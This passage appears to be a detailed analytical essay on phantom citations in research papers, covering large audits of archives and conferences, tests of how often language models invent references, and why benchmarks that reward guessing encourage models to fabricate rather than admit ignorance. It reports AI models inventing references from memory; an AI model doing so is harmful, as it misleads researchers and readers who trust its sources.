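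A pass-through rate is useful mainly for estimating how many fakes were submitted, which equals the number published divided by the rate. If conferences had accepted SCIgen papers as readily as Bohannon's targets accepted his, the 75 published per million would imply about 120 submitted for every million papers in print. If they had accepted only one in 20, it would imply 1,500, and reviewers would have been doing a good job against far more attempts.

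Neither the 62% nor the 17% can be applied directly to phantom citations. The flaws Bohannon planted were in the main results, where a reviewer ought to look, while a phantom is usually one line in a list of forty that few reviewers read closely, so phantoms should get through more often. But a reviewer who does look can check a reference with a quick search and needs no knowledge of chemistry. Researchers could test which effect is larger by putting a known number of phantoms into otherwise sound manuscripts, submitting them to a random sample of journals, and counting how many phantoms are published. Reports from editors can't replace this experiment because they leave out the phantoms that editors miss, as with one editor who told Nature that she had turned down a quarter of some 100 submissions in a single month over fake references.

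## How many references were untraceable just before language models, and how many are now?

Without that experiment, the best evidence is the phantom citations in published papers. Several teams have used software to check the reference lists of whole archives and conferences, and some teams included papers from before ChatGPT. Those earlier papers are the largest sample we have of how people cited sources without AI.

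### Three searches for 111 million references

The largest audit, by Zhao and colleagues, covers papers from January 2020 to August 2025 in four archives. Three hold preprints: arXiv, mainly for physics, mathematics and computing (44 million references); bioRxiv, for biology (21 million); and SSRN, for the social sciences and law (27 million). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and Zhao and colleagues took a random tenth of its recent papers (19 million references).

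They left out the 18.2% of references that had no title, because some fields don't print titles. They searched for the rest in three steps:

1. Software looked up each title in two large free indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted a record if the two titles differed by at most three characters, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. This matched 95.1% of the references.
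2. A language model sorted the remaining 4.9%. It removed news articles, official reports and other non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. It then extracted the titles again where the software had misread them, and a second search left 1.54%.
3. The team looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had the work itself, a "[CITATION]" record with at least three citations, or the exact title in at least three records.

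The threshold of three in the last step prevents a phantom from passing just because Google Scholar has indexed the paper that cites it. But the audit still misses phantoms that people have copied often, and it would almost certainly count the Van der Geer phantom as genuine.

To turn unmatched references into an estimate of phantoms, Zhao and colleagues fitted a regression that amounts to

unmatched share in month t = usual share for the cited journal + excess in month t.

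The estimate sets the excess to zero for November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Each cited journal has its own usual share of untraceable references, so the estimate doesn't rise just because authors start citing more journals that the indexes cover badly. Multiplying the excess by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of phantom references.

| Archive | Unmatched before ChatGPT | Excess in August 2025 (percentage points) | Estimated phantoms that month |
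|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | About 0.2–0.3% | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | About 0.05–0.15% | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 0.5% or more | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | About 0.05–0.1% | 0.27 | 8,140 |

The figures in the second column are approximate because Zhao and colleagues give the earlier levels only as a chart in their supplement. They describe the curves as fairly flat until late 2022 and steep from mid-2024, so the early level should be near the bottom of each chart's scale, and no higher than the top of the scale minus the later excess. For arXiv, the scale runs from 0.2% to 0.7% and the later excess is 0.39 percentage points, so the early level should be at most about 0.3%. On these figures, the unmatched share at least doubled in arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central.

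SSRN's high rate deserves less weight than the others. If 767 phantoms were 1.91% of the references, the team had only about 40,000 usable references from SSRN that month, about a tenth of the archive's monthly average. SSRN has also added many papers from outside the social sciences in recent years, although the rate still rose when the team excluded them.

The estimate of 146,932 phantoms in 2025 covers all four archives. The data stop in August, so Zhao and colleagues projected the rest of the year from an exponential curve fitted to the monthly counts. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, and its count appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample to the whole archive.

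A rising unmatched rate does not have to mean more phantoms. A paper from 2025 often cites other work from 2025, which the indexes may not have picked up yet, whereas they have had years to pick up the work that a 2020 paper cites. To test their estimate, Zhao and colleagues drew 100 unmatched references per archive from the third quarter of 2025, and eight students searched the web for each one without using AI tools. If the excess is ε and the earlier unmatched rate is u, the share of unmatched references that are phantoms should be

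ε / (ε + u).

For PubMed Central, that is about 73% to 84%. In all four archives, the estimated share was within the margin of error of the students' count, so slow indexing can't explain most of the rise.

There is also evidence that AI caused the excess. Across arXiv's subfields, it was higher where abstracts had more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

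### From preprint to journal

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether phantom references in preprints remained in the published versions. Of the bioRxiv preprints, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference. Journals or conferences had published 3,992 of these by December 2025, and the team could download 2,241 of the published versions from PubMed Central. They ran the same search on those versions and checked whether each unmatched title was still there. Some of the unmatched references were genuine, so they used a regression to estimate what share of the phantoms had survived, which gave the 85.3% mentioned earlier.

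The other 14.7% includes phantoms that authors removed themselves, so editors and reviewers caught less than that. But the sample overrepresents preprints that journals published quickly. Most phantoms date from mid-2024 or later, which left at most about 18 months for publication by December 2025, and a journal that reviewed a paper slowly and thoroughly may not have published it by then.

The rates in the two archives also suggest that journals remove few phantom citations. The excess in PubMed Central's published articles was 0.27 percentage points, slightly higher than bioRxiv's 0.21, though PubMed Central covers far more medicine. Rates were lower in the most influential tenth of its journals and higher in the least influential tenth. Among the remaining journals, they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

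arXiv's moderators do reject papers with phantoms more often than other papers. The phantom rate in rejected submissions had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they were probably reacting mainly to other faults in the same papers.

### The audit in The Lancet

The Lancet study mentioned earlier is a May 2026 letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who searched PubMed Central by a different method. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) gives the totals. The team started with 125.6 million references from 2,471,758 papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, a number that the biomedical index PubMed assigns to each article it lists, and excluded the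 other 23%.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software fetched the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details printed in the citing paper. If the two disagreed, the reference went through several filters and then a search of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of them listed it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

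They found 4,046 phantom references in 2,810 papers. Tay, a librarian who published an essay on ghost references under the name aarontay, distinguishes between counts of references and counts of papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one phantom | Phantoms per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

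The widely quoted twelvefold increase is the rise from about 4 to 51.3 in the right-hand column. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The twelvefold figure is higher partly because affected papers contained more phantoms, about 1.6 each in early 2026 compared with 1.1 in 2023. Over the whole period, review articles had 16.7 phantoms per 10,000 papers, and other papers had 10.6.

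Of the references the software called fabricated, 91% really were. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the team had validated the method on 500 records but had left out considerable detail about how it worked. The 9% error rate hardly affects the later figures, but it could matter for 2023. It implies about 360 false alarms among the 4,046 flagged references. If these were spread evenly over the papers, they would come to 1.5 per 10,000 papers, and more than a third of the phantoms counted in 2023 could be genuine references.

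The audit has no data from before ChatGPT, so 2023 can serve as a human baseline only if papers published that year were written without AI. Topaz and colleagues argue that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with AI would appear from mid-2024. But with that delay, a paper drafted with ChatGPT in December 2022 and submitted in January could have been published between April and August 2023. Their argument therefore holds only if researchers were also slow to start taking references from chatbots. Zhao and colleagues' curve, which is steepest from mid-2024, suggests that they were, but only the first few months of 2023 are safely free of AI.

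### Why the two audits differ twentyfold

Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper. At 51.3 phantoms per 10,000 papers, the rate in late 2025 was therefore

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013% of references.

Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same archive a few months earlier, which is about twenty times as high.

The difference in dates can't explain why Topaz and colleagues' figure is lower, because theirs is the later one and phantoms were becoming more common. Their false alarms can't explain it either, since removing them would lower the 0.013% and widen the gap. If the higher figure were wrong and the true rate were 0.013%, about 95% of Zhao and colleagues' excess would have to be genuine references that their software had missed. Their students would then have found few phantoms among the unmatched references from PubMed Central, but the count was consistent with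 about three quarters being phantoms.

The most likely explanation is the restriction to references with a PubMed identifier. PubMed can't assign a number to an article that doesn't exist, so a phantom can have one only by mistake. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report points out that few journals ask authors for these numbers. Publishers or PubMed Central usually add them, and the commenter suspects that their matching software sometimes gives a phantom a real article's number. Topaz and colleagues could find only phantoms that had received a number through this or a similar mistake. They may have missed some of those too, because software that matches by similarity would pick a real article with a similar title, and the first comparison might then fail to flag the phantom. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated precision but not recall, the share of all phantoms that the method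 finds.

We can work out how common phantoms would have to be among the excluded references to close the gap. If 77% of references have a phantom rate of 0.013% and the whole archive has a rate of 0.27%, the rate x in the other 23% must satisfy

0.77 × 0.013% + 0.23 × x = 0.27%,

which gives x ≈ 1.1%, or about one in 90. That seems plausible for the part of the reference list where nearly all phantoms should end up. It would also be easy to test. A random sample of 2,000 excluded references from late 2025 should contain about 22 phantoms if this explanation is right, and probably none if their rate is the same 0.013%.

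The same commenter found a 2025 article in a materials science journal with at least nine apparent phantoms. One listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and all nine had invented DOIs. The Lancet audit did not cover the article because PubMed does not index the journal. A search for other references that listed both a Doe and a Smith led to more than 300 other suspicious articles.

The Lancet figures are therefore better evidence of the trend than of the level. Even the trend could be wrong if, between 2023 and 2026, publishers changed how they attach identifiers.

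### What the conference audits add

Most of the other audits cover computing conferences, which publish peer-reviewed papers much as journals do in other fields. Xu and colleagues have the longest series, covering eight leading conferences in AI and computer security. The references they count as invalid include both untraceable works and real ones with badly garbled details. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers each year had at least one invalid reference, with an average of 0.89%. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%.

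These rates are more reliable than a purely automated count. The software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and sixteen assistants spent about a month looking for them. They found that 1,301 were genuine and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Of the remaining 739, 136 were garbled and 603 were untraceable. The team also checked 400 references that the software had accepted and found no invalid ones. That is weak evidence that the software missed few, because finding none in 400 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.9%, about 30 times the rate the team reported.

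GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, lists 100 phantom citations in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51 papers instead, and reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) divides the 53 papers by all 5,290 and gets 1.0%. Dividing by the 4,841 scanned is better and gives 1.1%.

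Russinovich and colleagues estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two likely phantoms. That is more than four times the share GPTZero found, even though GPTZero required only one phantom per paper. Part of the difference is that Russinovich and colleagues also counted likely phantoms, while GPTZero listed only confirmed ones.

The sharpest rise is in research on language processing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. It found phantom citations in 295 of 17,842 papers, and the share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Half of the affected papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

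| Audit | Papers | Earlier share affected | Share affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS | Not covered | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS | No comparable figure | About 5%, with two or more |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | 0.04% (2023) | 0.22% |

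Two later audits are smaller but include more checking by hand. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 phantoms among 464 references that software had flagged as suspicious, and all 30 were in the most recent papers. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of phantoms rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

The 0.14% rate in İlter's corrected audit has a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.25%. The whole interval is below Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv as a whole, even though İlter's papers are later and about AI. But the interval assumes that phantoms occur independently, and İlter's were clustered in a few papers. One affected paper more or fewer could change the rate considerably, so the two results may not conflict.

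### How low was the rate before AI?

Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, hypothesise in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that phantom citations made by people are "quite rare". They add that they know of no reports of any. Harzing and Dubin had both published such reports years earlier, but the audits support the claim that such citations are rare.

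Xu and colleagues provide the best estimate, because people checked every reference that their software flagged. They don't publish the number of untraceable references by year, but their totals set limits on it. Over the six years, 604 papers had an invalid reference, and 486 of these had an untraceable one. About 235 of the 604 were from 2025. Even if all 235 had an untraceable reference, so did at least 251 of the 41,774 papers from 2020 to 2024, or 0.6%. The share can't be higher than 0.89%, which is the share with any invalid reference. At 39 references per paper, this comes to roughly 0.02% of references, or one in 5,000.

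ChatGPT was available for two years of this period, but the yearly rates barely changed until 2025, so the figure for 2020 to 2022 is probably similar. Some of the untraceable works may also be real. One security paper cites a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that appears in Google Scholar only because the same group of researchers keeps citing it. Xu and colleagues suspect that such references are to internal documents that outsiders can't see.

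Zhao and colleagues' hand check gives a rough upper limit on the rate of phantoms made by people on arXiv. The students counted every phantom they found, whether a person or a machine had invented it. If people had been producing many phantoms all along, the students should have found clearly more than expected from the excess, and they did not. But a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Since 0.6% to 0.7% of arXiv's references were unmatched in August 2025, phantoms made by people could have amounted to about 0.07% of all references without being detected. The check would probably have detected a rate much above 0.1%, except for phantoms so widely copied that Google Scholar lists them.

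The Lancet audit's estimate is the lowest, at four phantoms per 10,000 papers in 2023, or about 0.001% of references (one in 100,000). This is almost certainly too low for reference lists as a whole, for the same reason that the audit's 2025 figure is.

The rate before AI was therefore probably between 0.001% and 0.1% of references, and about 0.02% at leading computing conferences. Sassen and Abt found higher rates, 0.3% to 0.4%, but their samples were much smaller, and they worked before web search, so they were less likely to find an obscure or badly garbled source.

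The highest of these figures is a hundred times the lowest, mainly because the estimate depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched. Zhao and colleagues would have reported 4.9% if they had stopped after their first search, and 1.54% after their second. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 0.12% of references, and the assistants reduced that to 0.03%. In İlter's corrected audit, the first automated pass marked 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five were phantoms. It classified the other eight phantoms as partial matches with real works.

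Matching error mostly cancels out when calculating the increase since 2022, but it remains in the earlier rate, where even a small error can be larger than the number of real phantoms. Repeating the students' check on unmatched references from 2021 would measure the earlier rate more directly. For example, if ten out of 100 from arXiv were phantoms, people would have been inventing about 0.02% to 0.03% of all arXiv references, close to the rate at the computing conferences.

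## Why and how often do AI models invent references?

Most of the phantom citations added to the literature since 2022 probably began with a language model writing a reference from memory, one likely word after another. If someone asks it for a source on night-shift nurses, it may start with a surname that often appears near that subject. That surname makes certain co-authors likely, the names make certain title words likely, and the journal, the year and the opening digits of the DOI follow from the rest. No step in this process checks the finished reference against a list of real works.

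This works better for famous papers than for obscure ones because a famous paper's authors, title and journal appear together many times in the training text. A reference that appeared only once influences the model much less than common patterns in the field do, so the most likely next word may belong to another paper. Accuracy should therefore rise with a paper's citation count, and a 2025 study by Niimi, cited by Rao and Callison-Burch, found that it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of that count. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, describes a similar result by Linardon and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for references on mental health. The model invented 6% of its references for major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% for less familiar disorders.

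The details that models get wrong also fit this account. In a follow-up to the Lancet audit, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Of the 7,581 responses that named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right author list. Typically the first author was correct and the model had made up the others. A paper's subject is a good clue to its journal but almost no help in guessing its fourth author. Identifiers are even harder to guess, since their digits may have no connection with the subject. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

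Models could also learn phantoms from the reference lists in their training text. aarontay thought this unlikely, because any one phantom makes up a tiny fraction of that text, but knew of no direct test. The biomedical experiment was a partial test. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a known phantom from a published paper. The models hardly ever reproduced it. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the phantom's title, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. A phantom with hundreds of citations, like Van der Geer's, might still be common enough for a model to learn.

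### Why a model that always answers must sometimes be wrong

Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues derived a lower limit for errors of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody could work out from other facts. It uses a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which goes back to Alan Turing.

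Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages, each stating a finding and giving its reference. Forty well-known findings appear in 20 passages each, and another 200 findings appear in one passage each. If we remove one passage at random, there is a 20% chance that it contains one of those 200 findings, in which case neither the finding nor its reference appears in the other 999 passages. A new question from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning a finding that was never in the training text.

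Even a model that remembers all 1,000 passages perfectly can only guess the reference in those cases. If there are 10,000 plausible references, the guess will almost always be wrong, so a model that always answers will be wrong about 20% of the time. The general result is

error rate ≥ s − δ − small corrections,

where s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of examples. The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible wrong answers increases. (With only 1,000 passages they would be too large for the formula to guarantee anything, so the example illustrates only the reasoning.) The term δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it favours and the probability that those answers really have.

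This argument uses the facts seen once to estimate the facts never seen. Real models probably do worse than the limit, because they also fail to retain many of the facts seen once.

References only partly meet the theorem's conditions. The facts must be arbitrary, but a journal or year isn't fully arbitrary, as the biomedical results show. The questions must also resemble the training text, so a student who asks only about famous papers will see an error rate below s, and a specialist may see a higher one. The lower limit covers every wrong answer, including garbled citations and real papers unrelated to the question, so it doesn't set a minimum for phantom citations alone.

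Most importantly, it applies only to a model that always answers from memory. It would not apply to a model that replied "I don't know" to every question about an unseen finding, or to one that looked the reference up. Kalai and colleagues point out that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates by storing a fixed set of questions and answers and having the system reply "I don't know" to everything else.

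They think language models seldom reply that way because developers train and select them with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while declining earns none, so guessing always pays. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess then earns an average of

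p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Declining also has a drawback, because a model may decline when it could have answered correctly. In the biomedical test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and had the lowest phantom rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. But it invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, invented references in 13.0% of all its responses.

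Opus 4.8 named a real paper in 37.7% of its responses. Opus 4.6, an earlier version that rarely declined, did so in at least 77.6%, and the published figures imply that it invented a reference in 13% to 22%. If refusals are the main difference between the two, Opus 4.8's refusals eliminated about 40 real references per hundred requests and prevented at most 12 phantoms. They are worthwhile only for someone who would give up more than three real references to avoid one phantom.

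### Generation rates from 2023 to 2026

William Walters and Esther Wilder made an early count in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched for all 636 works it cited. Phantoms made up 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4, the newer model.

They counted garbled citations separately and found substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's. Garbled citations still made up about 20% of all references for both models, because a larger share of GPT-4's references were real. The share of references that were both real and free of substantive errors rose from about 26% with GPT-3.5 to about 62% with GPT-4.

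Those rates no longer describe the best models. Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced a phantom, although some other models still did.

Queen and Zou fitted a trend to the results by release date, and call a finding "expired" once the fitted effect is a fifth of the original or less. Phantom citations have expired by this measure, so the fitted rate across large and small models had fallen to 11% or less by September 2026. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the project, describes the leading models' rates as at or near zero. However, with a few hundred references per model, a model that invented none in the test could still have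 a true rate of about 1%.

Other recent tests report much higher rates.

| Test | Models | What the model had to write | Phantom rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Short literature reviews | 55% and 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13, nearly all from 2025 | Lists of references on 40 areas of computing | 14% to 95% |
| Naser | 10, mostly small or cheap | References on topics in four fields | 11% to 57% |
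| Topaz and colleagues | 26, from March 2023 to May 2026 | One missing reference in a biomedical passage | 10% to 98% |
| Queen and Zou | 20, from July 2024 to September 2026 | Short literature reviews | Trend at 11% or less; rare in the two models named above |

The age of the models explains part of the gap. In the biomedical test, 55.4% of all responses were phantoms, compared with 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026. Those five came out in May or earlier, while Queen and Zou included models from as late as September.

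Topaz and colleagues also found that when a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest always named the fewest real papers. The 98% at the top of their range came from Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral. Most of Naser's ten models are also small, so their results are weak evidence of how well a developer's best model performs. Newer small models are not always better. Naser's figures for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but those for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

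The task may matter even more than the model. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite, and tends to choose works that were common in its training text, whereas a model that has to fill one particular gap can't choose. For the 50 biomedical passages where the original reference was a phantom, there may not have been a real paper that fitted the sentence. Long lists also make phantoms more likely. Suppose a model can recall 15 real works on a subject and always supplies as many references as the user requests. All of them can be real if the user requests ten, but half will be phantoms if the user requests 30.

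Naser found that all ten models invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points. This would be expected if recent papers have had less time to appear in training text. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because Naser's overall rates for the two wordings, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models, none of which exceeds 56.8%.

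Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requesting references causes the invention. But a model that gives no references can't invent any, so the result doesn't show how reliable its references would be if it gave them without being asked.

The rate of invented references varies between fields for the same reason it varies between famous and obscure papers. Naser cites a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which more than 80% of references were phantoms when the prompt mentioned a lower-income country. Queen and Zou list hallucinations in niche subjects as a problem that has weakened but not gone away. A low rate on general topics therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on a specialist's question.

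Some of the gap comes from how the studies counted invented references. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year, and counted anything below 80 as a hallucination. A reference with the exact title of a real paper but the wrong authors and year would score 60, although it is garbled rather than invented. When Naser had another model check samples with a web search, eight of 75 references in the lowest group turned out to be real, as did 71 of 75 in the borderline group just below 80. Naser's rates therefore probably overstate phantoms somewhat. Xu and colleagues' test has much less of this problem because it compared only titles. Their threshold would have wrongly rejected 0.4% of genuine references, which is small compared with the 14% or more that models invent.

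The remaining difference is search access. Topaz and colleagues tested models without web search, and according to Rao and Callison-Burch, so did the earlier studies they review, including Xu and colleagues'. Such tests measure what a model can recall, but many people now use chatbots that can search.

### Citing from a database and citing from the web

A search tool can all but eliminate phantoms if the language model never writes the reference itself. aarontay describes one such design for academic search tools:

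1. A database gives every stored piece of text its own identifier, such as K7Q2.
2. The tool retrieves the pieces that are relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer that cites them by identifier only.
3. An ordinary program checks that each identifier belongs to one of the retrieved pieces.
4. The program replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

The third step catches any identifier the model makes up. The model can still pick the wrong identifier from those retrieved, which gives the reader a real work that may not support the claim. This is a quotation error. aarontay cites a 2023 thesis that found no invented references from three early academic tools, Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace.

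The design still depends on the database, because a phantom with its own record would pass every step. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create records from unmatched references. Both can still contain real but worthless papers, including some machine-written ones that cite phantoms.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a weaker version of the same idea. Their three models first wrote a reference with the help of web search. A separate tool, clibib, then used an identifier such as a DOI to fetch the official record, and the model revised its reference to match. The share of references with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision made a correct detail wrong in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single step. The remaining errors show that looking up a record helps less if the lookup can fail or the model can still change the final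 text.

Ordinary chatbots search the open web, which has no fixed set of records to cite. aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5.2 Instant at the time, to find the phantom paper "Education governance and datafication". It replied that the paper existed and linked to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as a phantom by finding the social media post that had exposed it, but gave a different answer when aarontay reworded the question.

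The chatbot made the same mistake as a researcher who trusts a "[CITATION]" record in Google Scholar. A page that cites a phantom contains its title, authors and year, so it matches a search for the phantom. Ten such pages are no better evidence than one if they all copied the reference or got it from chatbots. It would be more reliable to accept only the work itself or a publisher's record of it as evidence.

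Search also works less well for new papers. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for much-cited older ones, even though all three models had search switched on. They take this as a sign that the models still relied heavily on memory, but weak search results must explain some of the gap. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2024, so it should have had neither group in memory, and the 2026 papers were probably harder to find.

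### Why published rates describe old models

By the time a study of a language model appears, the developer has usually released a successor. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared or evaluated language models. The median age of the newest model tested was 474 days (15.6 months) overall, 218 days for preprints and 504.5 days for journal articles. Among the 2026 publications for which a successor could be identified, 97% appeared after its release.

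Much of this delay comes before peer review. Among journal articles with usable dates, the newest model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Posting a preprint can therefore save more time than faster review.

Comparing a new tool with an old model can also make the tool look better than it is. Turner gives the example of OpenScholar, a system for searching scientific literature, which did better than a leading model at avoiding hallucinated citations. That model was GPT-4o, which was long out of date when Turner was writing. In Queen and Zou's project, most of the 50 findings had weakened or disappeared within 15 months of publication. If a typical model is 15.6 months old when the study appears, a finding about it may be out of date two and a half years after the model's release, while people still cite the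 article as new.

### Why phantoms in print increased while the best models improved

Publication delays help explain why the share of papers with a phantom citation rose about tenfold in the Lancet audit even as the best models improved. A journal article published in January 2026 may contain references its author got from a chatbot in early 2025 or before. The large audits end in August 2025 and February 2026, so they include no papers written with the models that Queen and Zou found to be reliable.

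Many authors also don't use the best model. Free chatbots often run smaller or faster models, which can be much worse at citing real papers. In the biomedical test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named a real paper with a working identifier in 34.6% of responses, compared with 13.1% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The growing use of AI has probably had the largest effect. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, although many of those authors will have used AI only to polish their prose. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 87.2% of the 94 researchers who gave usable answers used AI tools in their work. Among those who answered as authors, 41.5% admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them.

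Phantom references in print can easily become more common even as models improve, if authors use models more. Suppose models supplied 0.1% of references in 2023 and invented half of those, and that 40% of the phantoms survived checking. Phantoms would then make up 0.02% of published references. If models supplied 4% of references two years later and invented one in eight, with the same checking, the rate would be 0.2%, ten times as high, even though models invented references only a quarter as often. Authors may also have become less careful about checking, because someone who has looked up twenty references from a chatbot and found them all sound has less reason to look up the next one.

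Papers published in 2027 should help separate these causes. If the delay matters most, the publication rate should start to fall as work written with the models of autumn 2026 reaches print. If the rate keeps rising, growing use, weaker free models or less careful checking must be outweighing the improvement in the best models.

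## Is machine fabrication a new kind of failure or an old one at larger scale?

The rise in phantom citations could reflect a new kind of failure or an old one becoming more common. The librarian aarontay argues that it is an old one. Long before ChatGPT, people created phantoms by misremembering, merging and copying references, and Google Scholar gave some of these phantoms their own records. On this view, AI produces phantoms faster, but they spread through weaknesses that already existed. Even a model that never invented a reference could find an old phantom on the web and cite it.

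The same librarian, writing later as Tay, tested 100 references from academic search tools that use ordinary code to verify each citation, and found that such tools almost never give false ones. This supports the view that machine fabrication is an old kind of failure, because it suggests that a model's references, like a person's, are reliable when something checks them.

Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, thinks the failure is new. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), an interview on whether AI is causing a crisis in biomedical research, he said that careless authors used to give a wrong page number or misreport a finding, but the article they cited existed. The new references are to articles that don't exist, so a reader can't correct the error by going to the source. Topaz became interested in the problem after a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary added a false reference. He missed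 it when he checked the references, and a journal editor queried it.

Topaz is right about the proportions. Garbled citations outnumbered possible phantoms by about 93 to one in Sassen's sample, while GPT-4 produced almost as many phantoms as garbled citations in Walters and Wilder's test.

Part of that gap comes from how people work. An author who copies the details from an article in front of them may get an initial wrong but can't cite an article that doesn't exist. GPT-4 was generating citations from memory, which researchers seldom do. The proportions have changed, but this may reflect a change in working habits as much as a difference between people and machines.

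It is also unclear how many recent phantoms came from models. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the Lancet audit doesn't prove a model created each phantom it found, since paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and deliberate manipulation could also be responsible. At the conferences Xu and colleagues audited, the share of papers with an invalid reference in 2025 was less than double its earlier average. If the earlier rate had continued, more than half of the affected 2025 papers would have had one anyway.

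### Invention and copying

Someone must invent a phantom citation before others can copy it, so human phantoms involve both invention and copying. Model phantoms seem to be mostly invented. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Samar Ansari classified the 100 phantoms that GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers according to their main fault.

| Main fault | Phantoms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatars in virtual environments |
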